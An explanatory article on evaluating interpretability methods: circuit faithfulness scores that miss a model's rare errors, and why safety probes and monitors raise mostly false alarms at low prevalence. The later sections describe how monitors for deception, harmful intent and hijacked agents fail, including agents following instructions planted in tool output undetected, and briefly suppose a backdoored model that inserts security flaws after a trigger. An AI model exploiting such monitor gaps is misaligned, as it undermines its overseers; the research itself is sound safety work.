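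One failure involved a rare attribute, purple underparts. None of the four images that most strongly activated the matched features showed a bird with this attribute. Klotz and colleagues conclude that the autoencoder saw too few examples to learn it. That is plausible, but this is a single case from an autoencoder with 256 features, and they don't report how scores vary with frequency across all 312 attributes.

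A similar mismatch for orange upperparts had a different cause. The features encoded the color but not its position, so they also responded to birds with orange underparts. In a third case, striped breasts, some annotations were wrong. All three problems can lower F1, and Klotz and colleagues told them apart by looking at the images.

The edited images could help settle the purple case because they supply positives that the original photographs lack. But Klotz and colleagues edited only attributes that were among the most frequent for each part of the bird, so this test has not yet covered rare attributes, where it is most needed.

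## Can a circuit be faithful on average and miss the rare cases?

A label describes what makes one unit active, while a circuit is an attempt to explain how units combine to produce an answer. Researchers draw the network as a graph in which each node is a component and each edge connects a component to a later one that receives its output. In a language model, the main components are attention heads, which copy information from earlier words to later ones, and MLP layers, which process each position separately. A circuit is a subset of these nodes or edges.

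The best-known example is a circuit for indirect object identification, the two-name task from the earlier comparison of circuits. The prompt "Then, Sara and Courtney went to the hospital. Courtney gave a bone to" should end with "Sara". In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues worked out by hand a circuit of 26 attention heads that performs this task in GPT-2 small.

### How evaluators score a circuit

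To test a circuit, an evaluator runs its components normally and ablates everything else. There are several choices of replacement value:

- Zero ablation uses zeros.
- Mean ablation uses a component's average output over a set of prompts.
- Resample ablation uses the component's output on a different prompt. For the names task, this is usually a prompt with three different names, so that no name is repeated.
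- Optimal ablation uses constants that the evaluator trains to bring the circuit's output as close as possible to the model's.

The evaluator then measures how well the circuit does the task. For the names task, the usual measure is the logit difference, which is the raw score for the correct name minus the raw score for the other one. If m is the average logit difference over all prompts, normalized faithfulness is

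F = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_model − m_empty)

Here m_empty is the result with every component ablated. F is 0 when the circuit's average equals m_empty and 1 when it equals the model's average.

F depends only on averages, so rare errors barely affect it. Suppose the model's logit difference averages 3 overall and −0.5 on the 1% of prompts it gets wrong, and m_empty is 0. A circuit that gives +0.5 on those prompts and matches the model on all the others reproduces none of the model's errors. Its average is 3.01, so F is 1.003.

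F also measures how well the circuit performs the task, which is not the same as how closely it imitates the model. Correcting the model's mistakes raises F. An alternative is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the probabilities that the model and the circuit give to every possible next word w:

KL divergence = the sum, over all words w, of p_model(w) × ln(p_model(w) / p_circuit(w))

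It is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical, so a circuit doesn't score better by correcting the model's mistakes. But evaluators usually average it over prompts too.

Stricter tests can have the same weakness. In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) proposed that a circuit equivalent to the model should outscore the model on about half of all prompts. The names circuit failed this equivalence test. It also failed tests of whether it contained everything relevant to the task and nothing unnecessary. But a circuit could pass the equivalence test and still be wrong about a rare behavior, because changing its results on 1% of prompts changes its overall win rate by at most one percentage point.

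### Circuits that correct the model's mistakes

Zhang and colleagues compared the circuit's answers with the model's, instead of comparing average scores. They measured agreement separately on prompts the model got right (correct agreement) and prompts it got wrong (error agreement). An error counted as reproduced only if the circuit gave the same wrong answer.

Besides the manual circuit, they tested circuits from three automated methods. ACDC removes an edge if doing so barely changes the output. EAP-IG estimates each edge's effect from gradients and keeps the edges with the largest effects. Edge Pruning trains switches that turn edges on or off. The earlier comparison already included the EAP-IG circuit, and the table adds the circuits from ACDC and Edge Pruning. All the results are for mean ablation, and the overall column again weights the two kinds of agreement by how often the model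 errs.

| Circuit | F | Correct agreement | Error agreement | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% | 98.8% |
| ACDC | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% | 96.5% |
| EAP-IG | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% | 98.6% |
| Edge Pruning | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% | 97.5% |
| Always the correct name | not applicable | 100% | 0% | 99.1% |

The rule in the last row, like a stand-in that always answers "no", explains none of the errors but has the highest overall agreement.

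There are only two names to choose from, so a circuit that fails to reproduce an error gives the correct answer. The manual circuit gave the correct answer on 84.8% of the prompts that GPT-2 small got wrong. An engineer who used the circuit to find out why the model chose the wrong name would usually be unable to reproduce the error.

All three automated methods were designed to match the model's full output, whether or not its answer was correct. But the model answered only 135 of the 13,000 discovery prompts incorrectly, so those prompts carried about 1% of the weight.

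The choice of ablation also matters. Switching from resample to optimal ablation raised the manual circuit's overall agreement from about 90.8% to about 99.2%, but lowered its error agreement from 40.6% to 10.0%.

### Restoring what the manual circuit left out

Zhang and colleagues next searched for attention heads that would make the manual circuit reproduce more errors. They considered 3,574 possible additions, each consisting of one head at one position in the sentence, and scored each enlarged circuit by

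score = error agreement − 8 × (any fall in correct agreement beyond 0.5 points) − a penalty for size

This formula gives errors their own term, so their rarity doesn't reduce their influence. The search ended with 63 additions. On 26,000 new prompts, 225 of which the model got wrong, error agreement rose from 14.2% to 75.1%. The enlarged circuit reproduced 137 more of the model's errors but 106 fewer of its correct answers, a net gain of 31 prompts, so overall agreement rose by only 0.12 percentage points.

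Adding components tends to bring any circuit closer to the full model, so the result needs a control. Random additions with the same structure gave error agreements between 17.3% and 41.3%. Another control left the circuit unchanged but shifted its output toward the wrong name by a constant amount, chosen to lose the same number of correct answers, and gave an error agreement of 20.4%. The selected heads therefore do more than enlarge the circuit or make it err more often. Adding them also helped under resample ablation, raising error agreement from 40.9% to 60.9% and correct agreement from 91.4% to 97.7%.

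The drop in agreement on correct answers was less stable. On another 5,200 prompts, it was 0.85 points instead of 0.41, more than the search had allowed. If agreement on errors rose as much there as in the first test, overall agreement fell by about 0.3 points, and an evaluator choosing by the average would have rejected a circuit that reproduced about five times as many errors.

An attention head compares a query computed at the current position with keys computed at earlier positions, and this comparison determines where it reads. In the manual circuit, heads called name movers copy one of the names to the output. S-inhibition heads detect the repeated name and change the name movers' queries so that the name movers avoid it. This explanation doesn't involve the object, such as the bone.

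GPT-2 small wrongly completes the hospital sentence with "Courtney". In the enlarged circuit, the error arises in three steps:

1. Some of the restored heads read the object and pass information about it to the S-inhibition heads.
2. This changes how the S-inhibition heads read the repeated name, and so changes the queries they send to the name movers.
3. The name movers pay more attention to the repeated name and copy it.

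Zhang and colleagues tested this account on the 137 newly reproduced errors. When they inserted only the changed inhibition signal into the original circuit, it gave the model's wrong answer on 120 of them. When they then replaced the object information with information from a version of the same sentence about a snack, the enlarged circuit gave the correct name on 107. When they repeated the swap but held the S-inhibition heads' output fixed, 68 of those 107 corrections disappeared. The object therefore acts largely through the S-inhibition heads, though the experiment doesn't show which property of the object matters.

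They also found a second omitted computation, which changes how the network represents the correct name before the name movers attend to it. Its effect on the keys alone reproduced 35 of the 137 errors. In both cases, the original circuit contained the heads that produce the wrong answer but not the inputs that lead them to do so. The traces cover one circuit in one small model, and other errors may arise differently.

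### Searching for the worst prompts

In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) had already found that the names circuit was sensitive to the object. They argued that evaluators should check the inputs where a circuit differs most from the model, as well as the average. They combined 1,000 prompts with 1,000 replacement prompts, ran resample ablation on all million pairs, and recorded the KL divergence for each.

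For the names task, the mean was 5.15 and the maximum 14.64. If the model is almost certain of the next word, a divergence of 5.15 means that the circuit gives that word a probability of about 0.6%. By this measure, the circuit was poor even on average. One reason is that any replacement prompt could be paired with any original, even one with a different object and place. The mean fell to 0.59 when the replacement prompts had the same object and place as the originals, as in earlier evaluations, although Wang and colleagues' explanation implies that the object and place shouldn't matter.

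uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso ran both versions on two other circuits. One completes the documentation of a Python function by naming the next argument. The other completes sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year.

| Task | Mean, any replacement | Maximum, any replacement | Mean, matched | Maximum, matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
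| Function arguments | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Later year | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

The matched results for the names task show most clearly how an average can hide a failure. A divergence of 0.59 means the circuit gives a probability of about 55% to a word the model is sure of, and 99% of pairs had a divergence below 2.5. But the worst pair's divergence was more than 15 standard deviations above the mean. The later-year circuit did much better. Even with unmatched replacements, its most likely answer was the same as the model's in all ten of the worst cases.

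Failures on the names task often involved romantic objects. "Kiss" or "necklace" appeared in six of the ten worst unmatched pairs and seven of the ten worst matched pairs. To explain this, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some components outside the circuit are active only in romantic contexts. This is still a guess, and most of the other bad cases involved a basketball. The computation that Zhang and colleagues later traced supports the broader idea that the object affects which name the model chooses, although in their cases the model was wrong and the circuit was right.

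These romantic objects weren't rare in the data. The eight possible objects were equally likely, so about a quarter of the prompts mentioned a kiss or a necklace. The 2024 results show that an average can hide a failure in a sizable group of prompts, but they don't measure what happens when the group is rare. A maximum also can't reveal a behavior that is missing from the sample.

The worst cases also depend on the replacement prompt. One function, which had an argument called "file", was the replacement in seven of the ten worst unmatched pairs for the function task. The circuit often predicted "file" even though the original prompt didn't contain it. Such failures may reflect the inserted values more than how the model handles the original prompt.

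Extreme scores for single prompts can also come from dividing by a small number. Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, studied a version of F computed separately for each prompt. It compares how much the circuit's output and the model's output change when one input is swapped for another. For one sentence in a grammar task, the distance from a perfect score of 1 was 0.27 with a 31-edge circuit, but about 80 with a larger one. Such extreme values usually occurred where the swap barely affected the model's output, which made the denominator close to zero. Without the division, the gap between the two changes in output tended to be smaller on those prompts.

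This doesn't explain the 2024 results, because KL divergence involves no such division, but it is a reason not to compute F on the model's errors alone. The model's average logit difference on those prompts is negative and often close to zero. An empty circuit with no information about the repeated name should also average about zero. F would then divide one small difference by another, a problem that counting matching answers avoids.

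### When the ablation picks the wrong circuit

Another test of a faithfulness score is whether it favors the better of two circuits of the same size. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) judged each circuit by how often it gave the model's answer on 100 held-out prompts, or a valid answer in the later-year task. They then checked whether KL divergence, averaged over other prompts, favored the better circuit. On four tasks in pretrained language models, it favored the worse one in 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs, depending on the discovery method.

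Those figures are for resample ablation, where the preferred circuit was worse by only one or two percentage points on average. With zero ablation, the gap could be much larger. Among edited versions of the later-year circuit, the preferred one was worse in 53.4% of pairs, by an average of 25.5 points.

Geng and colleagues attribute these mistakes partly to what they call context distortion. Ablation is meant to isolate the circuit, but it also changes the inputs of the components inside it. One circuit may rank higher only because it is less affected by these artificial inputs. To test this, they selected 100 pairs that the score consistently misranked and restored some of the original signals from outside the circuits. This corrected the ranking in 96 pairs. In 60 of them, restoring about one twentieth of the groups of connections they had defined was enough.

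A circuit that fails to reproduce an error may be incomplete, or the replacement values may have disrupted it. These explanations overlap when a component inside the circuit depends on context from a component outside it. Zhang and colleagues' repair worked under both mean and resample ablation, which suggests that the manual circuit was incomplete.

Context distortion is a separate problem from rarity, and the comparison by Geng and colleagues still has the usual weakness on rare cases. With 100 held-out prompts and a 0.9% error rate, a names test contains about one model error, so a circuit could win most of these comparisons without reproducing any errors.

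### Is rarity the cause?

Errors are rare, so the circuit's failure on them lowers overall agreement only slightly. Their rarity could also help cause the failure, because most discovery methods average each edge's importance over the prompts. This puts an edge that matters only on rare prompts at the same disadvantage as an autoencoder feature for a rare concept.

In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested this disadvantage by varying how common a task was. They mixed prompts from the names task with prompts that ask GPT-2 small to continue a repeated sequence, then used EAP-IG to find one circuit for the mixture. They compared this circuit's faithfulness on the names task with that of a circuit found using names prompts alone.

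| Share of names prompts in the mixture | Faithfulness relative to a dedicated circuit |
|---|---|
| 0% | −0.75 |
| 30% | 0.88 |
| 40% | about 1 |

A circuit can therefore represent a task well even when the task makes up a minority of the examples. But the smallest nonzero share tested was 10%, which is ten times the share of errors in the names data and 100 times a prevalence of 0.1%. Rai and colleagues warn that averaging may only partly recover a mechanism that few examples use, but their experiment didn't test the low shares where that risk is greatest.

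Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of rarity by giving errors half the total weight during an ACDC search. Agreement on errors rose from 9.3% to 37.0%, so their low weight was part of the problem. But agreement on correct answers fell from 98.7% to 91.0%. On 100,000 prompts with 884 errors, the reweighted circuit would reproduce about 245 more errors and about 7,600 fewer correct answers. Using 500 different errors and 500 correct prompts for discovery gave similar results, with 44.2% agreement on errors and 91.4% on correct answers, so both circuits still missed most of the errors.

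Rarity doesn't seem to fully explain the gap, because circuits can match errors less often than correct answers even when errors are common. In one test of a Gemma model on multiple-choice science questions, 38.4% of the discovery examples were errors. A circuit with 1% of the edges matched 80.3% of the model's correct answers and 54.4% of its errors. On the function-argument task, the model was wrong on 35% of the test prompts, and under mean ablation the manual circuit matched 77.1% of its correct answers and 35.8% of its errors. An EAP-IG circuit for the same task matched 65.6% of correct answers and 69.4% of errors, so a gap isn't inevitable.

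Another possible cause is that in many errors the model barely prefers the wrong answer, so a small change in the scores can reverse its choice. Zhang and colleagues therefore compared errors with correct answers on which the model's top two candidates were just as close. On science questions answered by a Llama model, this removed the gap for a circuit with 2% of the edges. The circuit matched 54.9% of errors and 80.0% of all correct answers, but only 46.7% of the close correct answers. Other gaps remained, including gaps of 15 to 21 points for Gemma on easier questions at several circuit sizes.

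On the names task, close calls explain little of the manual circuit's failure. Under mean ablation, the circuit matched 94.9% of the model's close correct answers but only 14.8% of the errors paired with them. On the other 85.2% of those errors, it gave the correct name. Random noise in the model's scores would have reversed close calls in both directions about equally often, so the circuit is strongly biased toward the correct answer. This may be because its designers were looking for the components that let the model do the task.

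Rarity is therefore only one of several reasons a circuit can miss a model's errors. When errors are rare, missing them has little effect on the overall score, and discovery methods neglect components that matter mainly for errors. But circuits also miss common errors, sometimes because the wrong answer only narrowly beat the correct one, and sometimes because the circuit omits influences that work against the correct answer.

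Model errors are also an imperfect stand-in for other rare behaviors. They are convenient to study because anyone with an answer key can find them. But a model that inserts a security flaw only after a trigger phrase might do so confidently, using components that are otherwise inactive. If the discovery data included the trigger, this behavior could be easier to reproduce than a close call between answers. Without the trigger, those components would get no weight. None of these studies tested such a behavior.

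### Do rare inputs need their own circuit?

Finding a separate circuit for the rare cases doesn't show that the model handles them differently. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) ran ACDC on a copying task using tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common, and extracted 75 circuits from five models. The circuits had different edges, and those for rare tokens were larger.

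The differences had little effect on what the circuits did. Edges found in only one band also helped on the others. In every model but the smallest, the edges shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. The same tests detected a difference in small networks that the researchers had trained to use two separate rules. However, the tests could have missed an advantage smaller than one to three percentage points, and they covered rare tokens, which are not the same as rare behaviors.

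Models do seem to use different components for other variations in the input. Rai and colleagues compared 136 pairs of variants of the same task, such as sentences with two or three names. In 43 pairs, each circuit also worked on the other variant. In 86, only one did, and in seven, neither did. Wu and colleagues likewise found different circuits for prompts with different wording. An evaluator therefore needs to run each circuit on the other group's inputs, not just compare the circuits' edges.

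A circuit's measured accuracy also depends on which edges the evaluator keeps. Some evaluations keep every outgoing edge of a component if the circuit includes any of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this inflated accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the edges the method had selected. A circuit could therefore appear to cover rare cases because of connections that aren't part of it.

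Rai and colleagues propose clustering prompts by which edges matter for each one, then finding a circuit for every cluster. In the seven pairs where neither circuit worked on the other variant, the clusters largely separated the two variants. For the other pairs, the circuits were not consistently more distinct than those from random groups. The method may also work poorly on very rare mechanisms, because a dataset of 1,000 prompts, the size they used, would contain only about nine errors on the names task.

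### Would another sample give the same circuit?

With so few examples, chance strongly affects which components a method finds. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample. They found that a component's measured importance varies widely from one prompt to the next, even when computed exactly. As a result, small changes in the data can produce very different circuits when a method averages scores over a dataset and keeps the highest-scoring edges. They recommend repeating the search on resampled data and reporting how much the circuits differ.

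Wu and colleagues reduced this variation with a new way of scoring edges, based on how each activation changes as the input moves gradually from one prompt to another. Circuits from different samples overlapped at least as much as with EAP-IG, and often more. But the method still averages scores over prompts, so it doesn't give a rare mechanism more weight.

Stability can even conflict with sensitivity to rare cases. *Certified Circuits* (2026) presents a method that guarantees the circuit stays the same under a limited number of edits to the discovery data, and reports that its circuits are smaller and generalize better to unfamiliar data. But if the guarantee covers the deletion of any five examples, and the dataset contains only three examples of a rare behavior, then those three had no influence on the circuit, because the method would have produced the same one without them.

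A different guarantee limits the circuit's error directly. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) starts from a set of chosen inputs and considers every input within a fixed distance of them. For all of these inputs z, the circuit must satisfy

distance between circuit(z) and model(z) ≤ δ

where δ is a tolerance set in advance and the replacement values are fixed. No input in the region can be an exception, however rare it is. But the guarantee doesn't extend beyond the region, so it covers a rare behavior only if at least one of the chosen inputs is close to a case in which the behavior occurs.

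## Why does an accurate probe raise mostly false alarms?

A probe is meant to detect whether some property holds, such as whether a request is harmful or a statement is deceptive. Probes take little enough compute to run on every input, so developers can use them as alarms. But when the property is rare, most of a probe's alarms can be false even if it classifies 99% of cases correctly.

### How to train a probe and set its threshold

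Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trains probes for harmful requests by a typical procedure:

1. Collect prompts with known labels. Tsatsos used 450 from XSTest, a set in which safe prompts contain the same alarming words as unsafe ones ("How can I kill a Python process?").
2. Run each prompt through the model and record the activations at one layer, averaged over the last eight tokens. This gives a list x of 3,584 to 5,120 numbers, depending on the model.
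3. Fit a logistic regression, which learns a list of weights w and an offset b.
4. Score any new prompt as w · x + b, the weighted sum of its activations plus the offset.

A simpler method does not use regression. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, Llorente-Saguer (2026) subtracted the average activations of 100 harmless prompts from those of 100 harmful ones, then scored new prompts by how far their activations lie along the resulting direction.

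A score becomes an alarm only when someone chooses a threshold. Evaluators usually do this by scoring a separate set of negatives and finding the value that only a small share of them exceed. The size of that set limits how strict the threshold can be. If an evaluator sets the threshold at the highest score among m negatives, the chance that more than a share α of all negatives would score above it is (1 − α)^m. Gao (2026) calculates in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that an evaluator needs 59 negatives to be 95% confident that the false positive rate is at most 5%. By the same formula, a limit of 1% requires 299 negatives, and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. The negatives must also be independent of one another and resemble those the probe will score in use.

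### From error rates to precision

Suppose a probe with recall R and false positive rate F checks N cases at prevalence p. There are pN positives, and the probe flags pRN of them. There are (1 − p)N negatives, and it flags (1 − p)FN of those. Precision is the true alarms divided by all alarms, and N cancels:

precision = pR / (pR + (1 − p)F)

With R = 0.9, F = 0.01 and p = 0.001, a probe that checks 100,000 cases raises 90 true alarms and 999 false ones. About 8% of its alarms are real, even though it classifies 99.0% of all cases correctly. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) uses these figures, and two of the other combinations below, for a hypothetical defense against AI-assisted fraud.

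| Prevalence | Recall | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 90% | 1% | 45,000 | 500 | 98.9% |
| 1% | 90% | 1% | 900 | 990 | 47.6% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 1% | 90 | 999 | 8.3% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 1% | 100 | 999 | 9.1% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47.4% |

At 0.1% prevalence, cutting the false positive rate to a tenth raises the probe's precision almost sixfold, while catching the ten positives it misses raises precision by less than one percentage point.

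Writing the formula in odds makes the requirement clearer:

precision / (1 − precision) = p / (1 − p) × R / F

*The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (Pollanen, 2026) uses this relation to study tools that predict whether defendants awaiting trial will be arrested for a violent offense. The likelihood ratio, R/F, is how many times more often a tool flags a positive than a negative. For at least half of all alarms to be real, this ratio must be at least 99 at 1% prevalence and 999 at 0.1%. The probe in the example has a ratio of 90. Pollanen estimates that current tools for defendants have ratios between 2 and 6, but a 3% rate of violent re-arrest would require about 32.

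Recalibration adjusts scores to match observed frequencies, but it can't close this gap. Pollanen proves that any adjustment that keeps cases in the same order leaves R/F unchanged at the corresponding threshold. A well-calibrated probe would correctly assign a probability of about 8% to an average alarm, but it would still raise the same alarms.

A second detector can help if it makes different mistakes. If its recall and false positive rate match the first detector's and its errors are independent, it will confirm 81 of the 90 true alarms and about 10 of the 999 false ones. Keeping only the confirmed alarms raises precision to 89% but lowers recall to 81%. But if both detectors react to the same alarming words, the second will confirm many of the first one's mistakes.

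Whether 8% precision is acceptable depends on what happens after an alarm. A reviewer who reads all 1,089 flagged transcripts will find 90 of the 100 positives, while the same number of randomly chosen transcripts would contain about one positive. A system that automatically blocks every flagged user would wrongly block 999 people.

### When AUROC and AUPRC help, and when they mislead

Researchers usually summarize a probe by its AUROC. McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, derive formulas that show how it differs from AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve. Let t be the score of a randomly chosen positive, F(t) the share of negatives that score above t, and A(t) the share of all cases that do. Then

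AUROC = 1 − the average of F(t)

AUPRC = 1 − (1 − p) × the average of F(t) / A(t)

The first formula doesn't contain p, so AUROC is the same at every prevalence as long as the positives and the negatives each keep the same mix of scores. This is useful for comparing detectors tested on different data. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), for example, uses AUROC to compare probes for tool-calling errors in language models that make such errors at different rates. It also divides each AUPRC by the error rate, so that random guessing always scores 1. The maximum score still varies with the error rate, since a perfect detector would score 2 at an error rate of 50% and 100 at 1%.

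AUROC can mislead someone choosing a detector to deploy, because it averages over false positive rates that no one would tolerate. Consider two detectors:

- Detector A scores 1% of negatives above every positive, and all other negatives below every positive.
- Detector B scores 98% of positives above every negative, and scatters the other 2% randomly among the negatives.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
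|---|---|---|
| AUROC, any prevalence | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| AUPRC, 50% prevalence | 0.954 | 0.994 |
| AUPRC, 0.1% prevalence | 0.047 | 0.980 |
| Precision at 90% recall, 0.1% prevalence | 8.3% | 100% |

This difference is milder in real detectors. Llorente-Saguer tested three ways of fitting a probe direction on 12 small language models, as well as ShieldGemma, a released nine-billion-parameter safety classifier. The last column shows the result of applying the precision formula to the published figures.

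| Detector | AUROC | Recall at 1% false positives | Precision at 0.1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction optimized for AUROC | 0.982 | 0.797 | 7.4% |
| Difference of averages | 0.975 | 0.706 | 6.6% |
| Angle-based direction | 0.962 | 0.607 | 5.7% |
| ShieldGemma | 0.94 | 0.30 | 2.9% |

AUROC can also understate how badly a probe has degraded. Llorente-Saguer applied a direction fitted on the base version of Gemma-3 to the instruction-tuned version. Its AUROC was 0.922, compared with 0.979 for a direction fitted on the instruction-tuned version itself. But its recall at a 1% false positive rate was 0.175, compared with 0.751.

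AUPRC reflects prevalence, so it is more informative than AUROC for deployment if the test data have the prevalence expected in use. McDermott and colleagues argue against the common advice to prefer AUPRC whenever data are imbalanced. In their analysis, correcting a single mistake, where a negative scores just above a positive, raises AUROC by the same amount anywhere in the ranking but raises AUPRC more near the top. AUPRC therefore suits a team that can review only the highest-scoring cases. It is a poor fit when a missed positive is far worse than a false alarm, because the positives most likely to be missed have low scores.

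AUPRC's emphasis on high scores also favors common kinds of positives over rare ones. In one simulation with two groups, where the prevalences were 5% and 1%, McDermott and colleagues repeatedly reshuffled the scores slightly and kept the version with the highest AUPRC. The AUROC rose for the 5% group and fell for the 1% group. On real data, the evidence for this effect was mixed when the groups had similar prevalences and clearer when the prevalences were further apart. A developer who uses AUPRC to choose one probe for several kinds of misbehavior may therefore get a probe that works best on the most common kind.

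For deployment, a more direct approach is to compare probes by their recall at a false positive rate the operator can tolerate. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) reports recall at 1% false positives and a version of AUROC that puts the false positive rate on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the range from 0.1% to 1% counts as much as the range from 10% to 100%. But a 1% false positive rate is still too high for a very rare behavior. At 0.1% prevalence, even a probe with perfect recall would have a precision of only 9.1%.

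### Measured precision when positives are rare

Few evaluations test detectors at realistic prevalences. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined 11 evaluations of detectors for compromised or abnormal AI agents. In test sets with both positive and negative samples, 16% to 86% of samples were positive, and no evaluation varied that share.

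They then tested their own detectors, which look for hijacking in the record of an agent's tool calls instead of in a model's activations. The same precision formula applies. Their main test set had 831 attacked runs and 825 negatives, and they set each threshold to catch 80% of the attacks in the training data. The precision at 2% is the published figure, and the other precision figures are calculated from the published error rates.

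| Detector | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate | Precision on the test set | Precision at 2% | Precision at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior features | 0.830 | 0.795 | 0.284 | 0.74 | 0.054 | 0.003 |
| Behavior and tool features | 0.879 | 0.771 | 0.192 | 0.80 | 0.076 | 0.004 |
| Sequence model | 0.936 | 0.682 | 0.045 | 0.94 | 0.238 | 0.015 |

At 2% prevalence, the second detector would raise 203 alarms for every 1,000 runs, with about 12 false alarms for each true one. Its AUPRC falls from 0.523 at 10% prevalence to 0.156 at 1%, while its AUROC stays at 0.879.

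The probe's precision also depends on the mix of negatives. It flagged 11.8% of ordinary harmless runs but 38.7% of "hard negatives", harmless runs that are difficult to tell from attacks. At 2% prevalence, precision is 0.117 if all the negatives are ordinary, 0.076 with the test set's mix, and 0.039 if all of them are hard. Keeping the test set's mix but halving prevalence to 1% would also give 0.039. Abbasi and colleagues conclude that the mix of negatives matters as much as prevalence. That is reasonable for moderate changes in prevalence, but the fall from 2% to 0.1% reduces precision about 19-fold, far more than any change in the mix.

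Probes also flag many harmless requests that sound dangerous. Tsatsos tested the XSTest probes on requests of this kind from the OR-Bench benchmark, and the probes flagged 29% to 42% of them. If such requests made up 1% of an assistant's traffic, they alone would add 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points to the false positive rate. If real positives made up 0.1% of traffic, that would mean three or four false alarms for each one.

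One detector in the study by Abbasi and colleagues, which read the full text of each run, had an AUROC of 0.999 and flagged none of the 825 negatives. That result is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of about 0.4%, which would mean a precision of only about 15% at 0.1% prevalence. The detector had also learned to recognize the benchmark's text templates, because each category of run came from its own template. On a second benchmark, its AUROC was 0.520, barely above chance.

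Gao measured the effect on monitors that do use activations. In one test, the monitors had to detect whether a user's request involved high stakes. A monitor that combined a probe with a text classifier had an AUROC of 0.957, but its recall was only 0.642 at a threshold set to allow at most 5% false positives. Recall was low partly because the threshold was conservative. Only 69 negatives were available for setting it, so the method had to use the highest score among them, and the actual false positive rate on the test data was 0.7%. A threshold set to allow at most 10% gave an actual rate of 2.3% and a recall of 0.742.

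That 0.7% false-alarm rate is uncertain. The published figures fit two false alarms among 302 negatives, which is compatible with a true rate from about 0.1% to 2.4%. At 0.1% prevalence, the monitor's precision could therefore be anywhere from 3% to 45%.

Thresholds can also fail on new data. Gao used another set of monitors to predict whether an agent would follow instructions an attacker had planted in a tool's output. Thresholds meant to allow a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% to 20.0% on the test tasks, a gap unlikely to be due to chance. One monitor had an AUROC of 0.922 across individual attempts, yet at its 5% threshold it detected none of the 38 cases in which the agent followed the planted instructions.

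Checking a conversation repeatedly makes a false alarm more likely. If a probe has a false positive rate of F per check and its errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in n checks of a harmless conversation is 1 − (1 − F)^n. At F = 0.05, that chance is about 40% after ten checks. At F = 0.01, it is about 10% after ten checks and 63% after 100. Precision per conversation depends on this larger rate.

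Optimizing a monitor for the relevant threshold may help more than optimizing its AUROC. Gao trained a monitor to predict refusals and perform well at false positive rates up to 10%. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but its recall at the 10% threshold rose from 0.778 to 0.811 and its false positive rate dropped. Gao treats this result as exploratory because the test results were already known. A similar attempt for the 5% threshold reduced recall from 0.719 to 0.574.

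### Training a probe with one to ten positives

Rarity also limits training, because a developer who wants a probe for a rare kind of misbehavior may have thousands of negative examples but only a handful of positive ones. In *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether it is better to train on all the negatives or to discard most of them to balance the classes.

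They tested probes on recognizing spam in the Enron email collection and dishonest answers in MASK, an honesty benchmark. For each task, they trained several types of probe with one to ten positive examples. The imbalanced training sets had about 1,750 negatives for spam and 340 for honesty, while the balanced ones had as many negatives as positives. The extra negatives raised AUROC by an average of 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty.

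Hackstein and Bender's calculation about accidental matches suggests one reason. With only a few negative examples, a probe can't separate the features its positive examples share by coincidence from the other features they share.

The extra negatives didn't clearly help with a different kind of spam. When Tyagi and Heimersheim tested the email probes on text messages, the extra negatives raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.012 but lowered their recall at 1% false positives by 0.031. With 50 to 150 positives, AUROC fell by 0.011 and recall by 0.059. The probes may have learned from the negatives what ordinary email looks like, which is less useful for recognizing ordinary text messages.

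They also tried creating more positives. They showed GPT-4o mini the real spam emails and any synthetic ones it had already written, then asked for five new ones at a time, rejecting batches that contained duplicates. Doubling or tripling the number of positives this way worked best, and helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones. Multiplying it by 10 or 20 generally made the probes worse.

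Probes that used sparse autoencoder features kept improving even at the highest ratios, but probes that compare each case with the average positive got much worse. Tyagi and Heimersheim suggest that repetitive synthetic emails pulled that average away from real spam. Larger language models generally needed fewer positives, although some small models did better than larger ones on text messages.

The small number of positives can be misleading because, in some comparisons, Tyagi and Heimersheim used a separate balanced set to choose how strongly to regularize each probe and didn't count the positives in that set. A developer with only five examples of a dangerous behavior would have no such set and would have to choose the regularization strength another way.

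Half of the test set was positive, which makes precision look far better than it would be in use, where positives are rare. This doesn't bias AUROC or recall at a given false positive rate.

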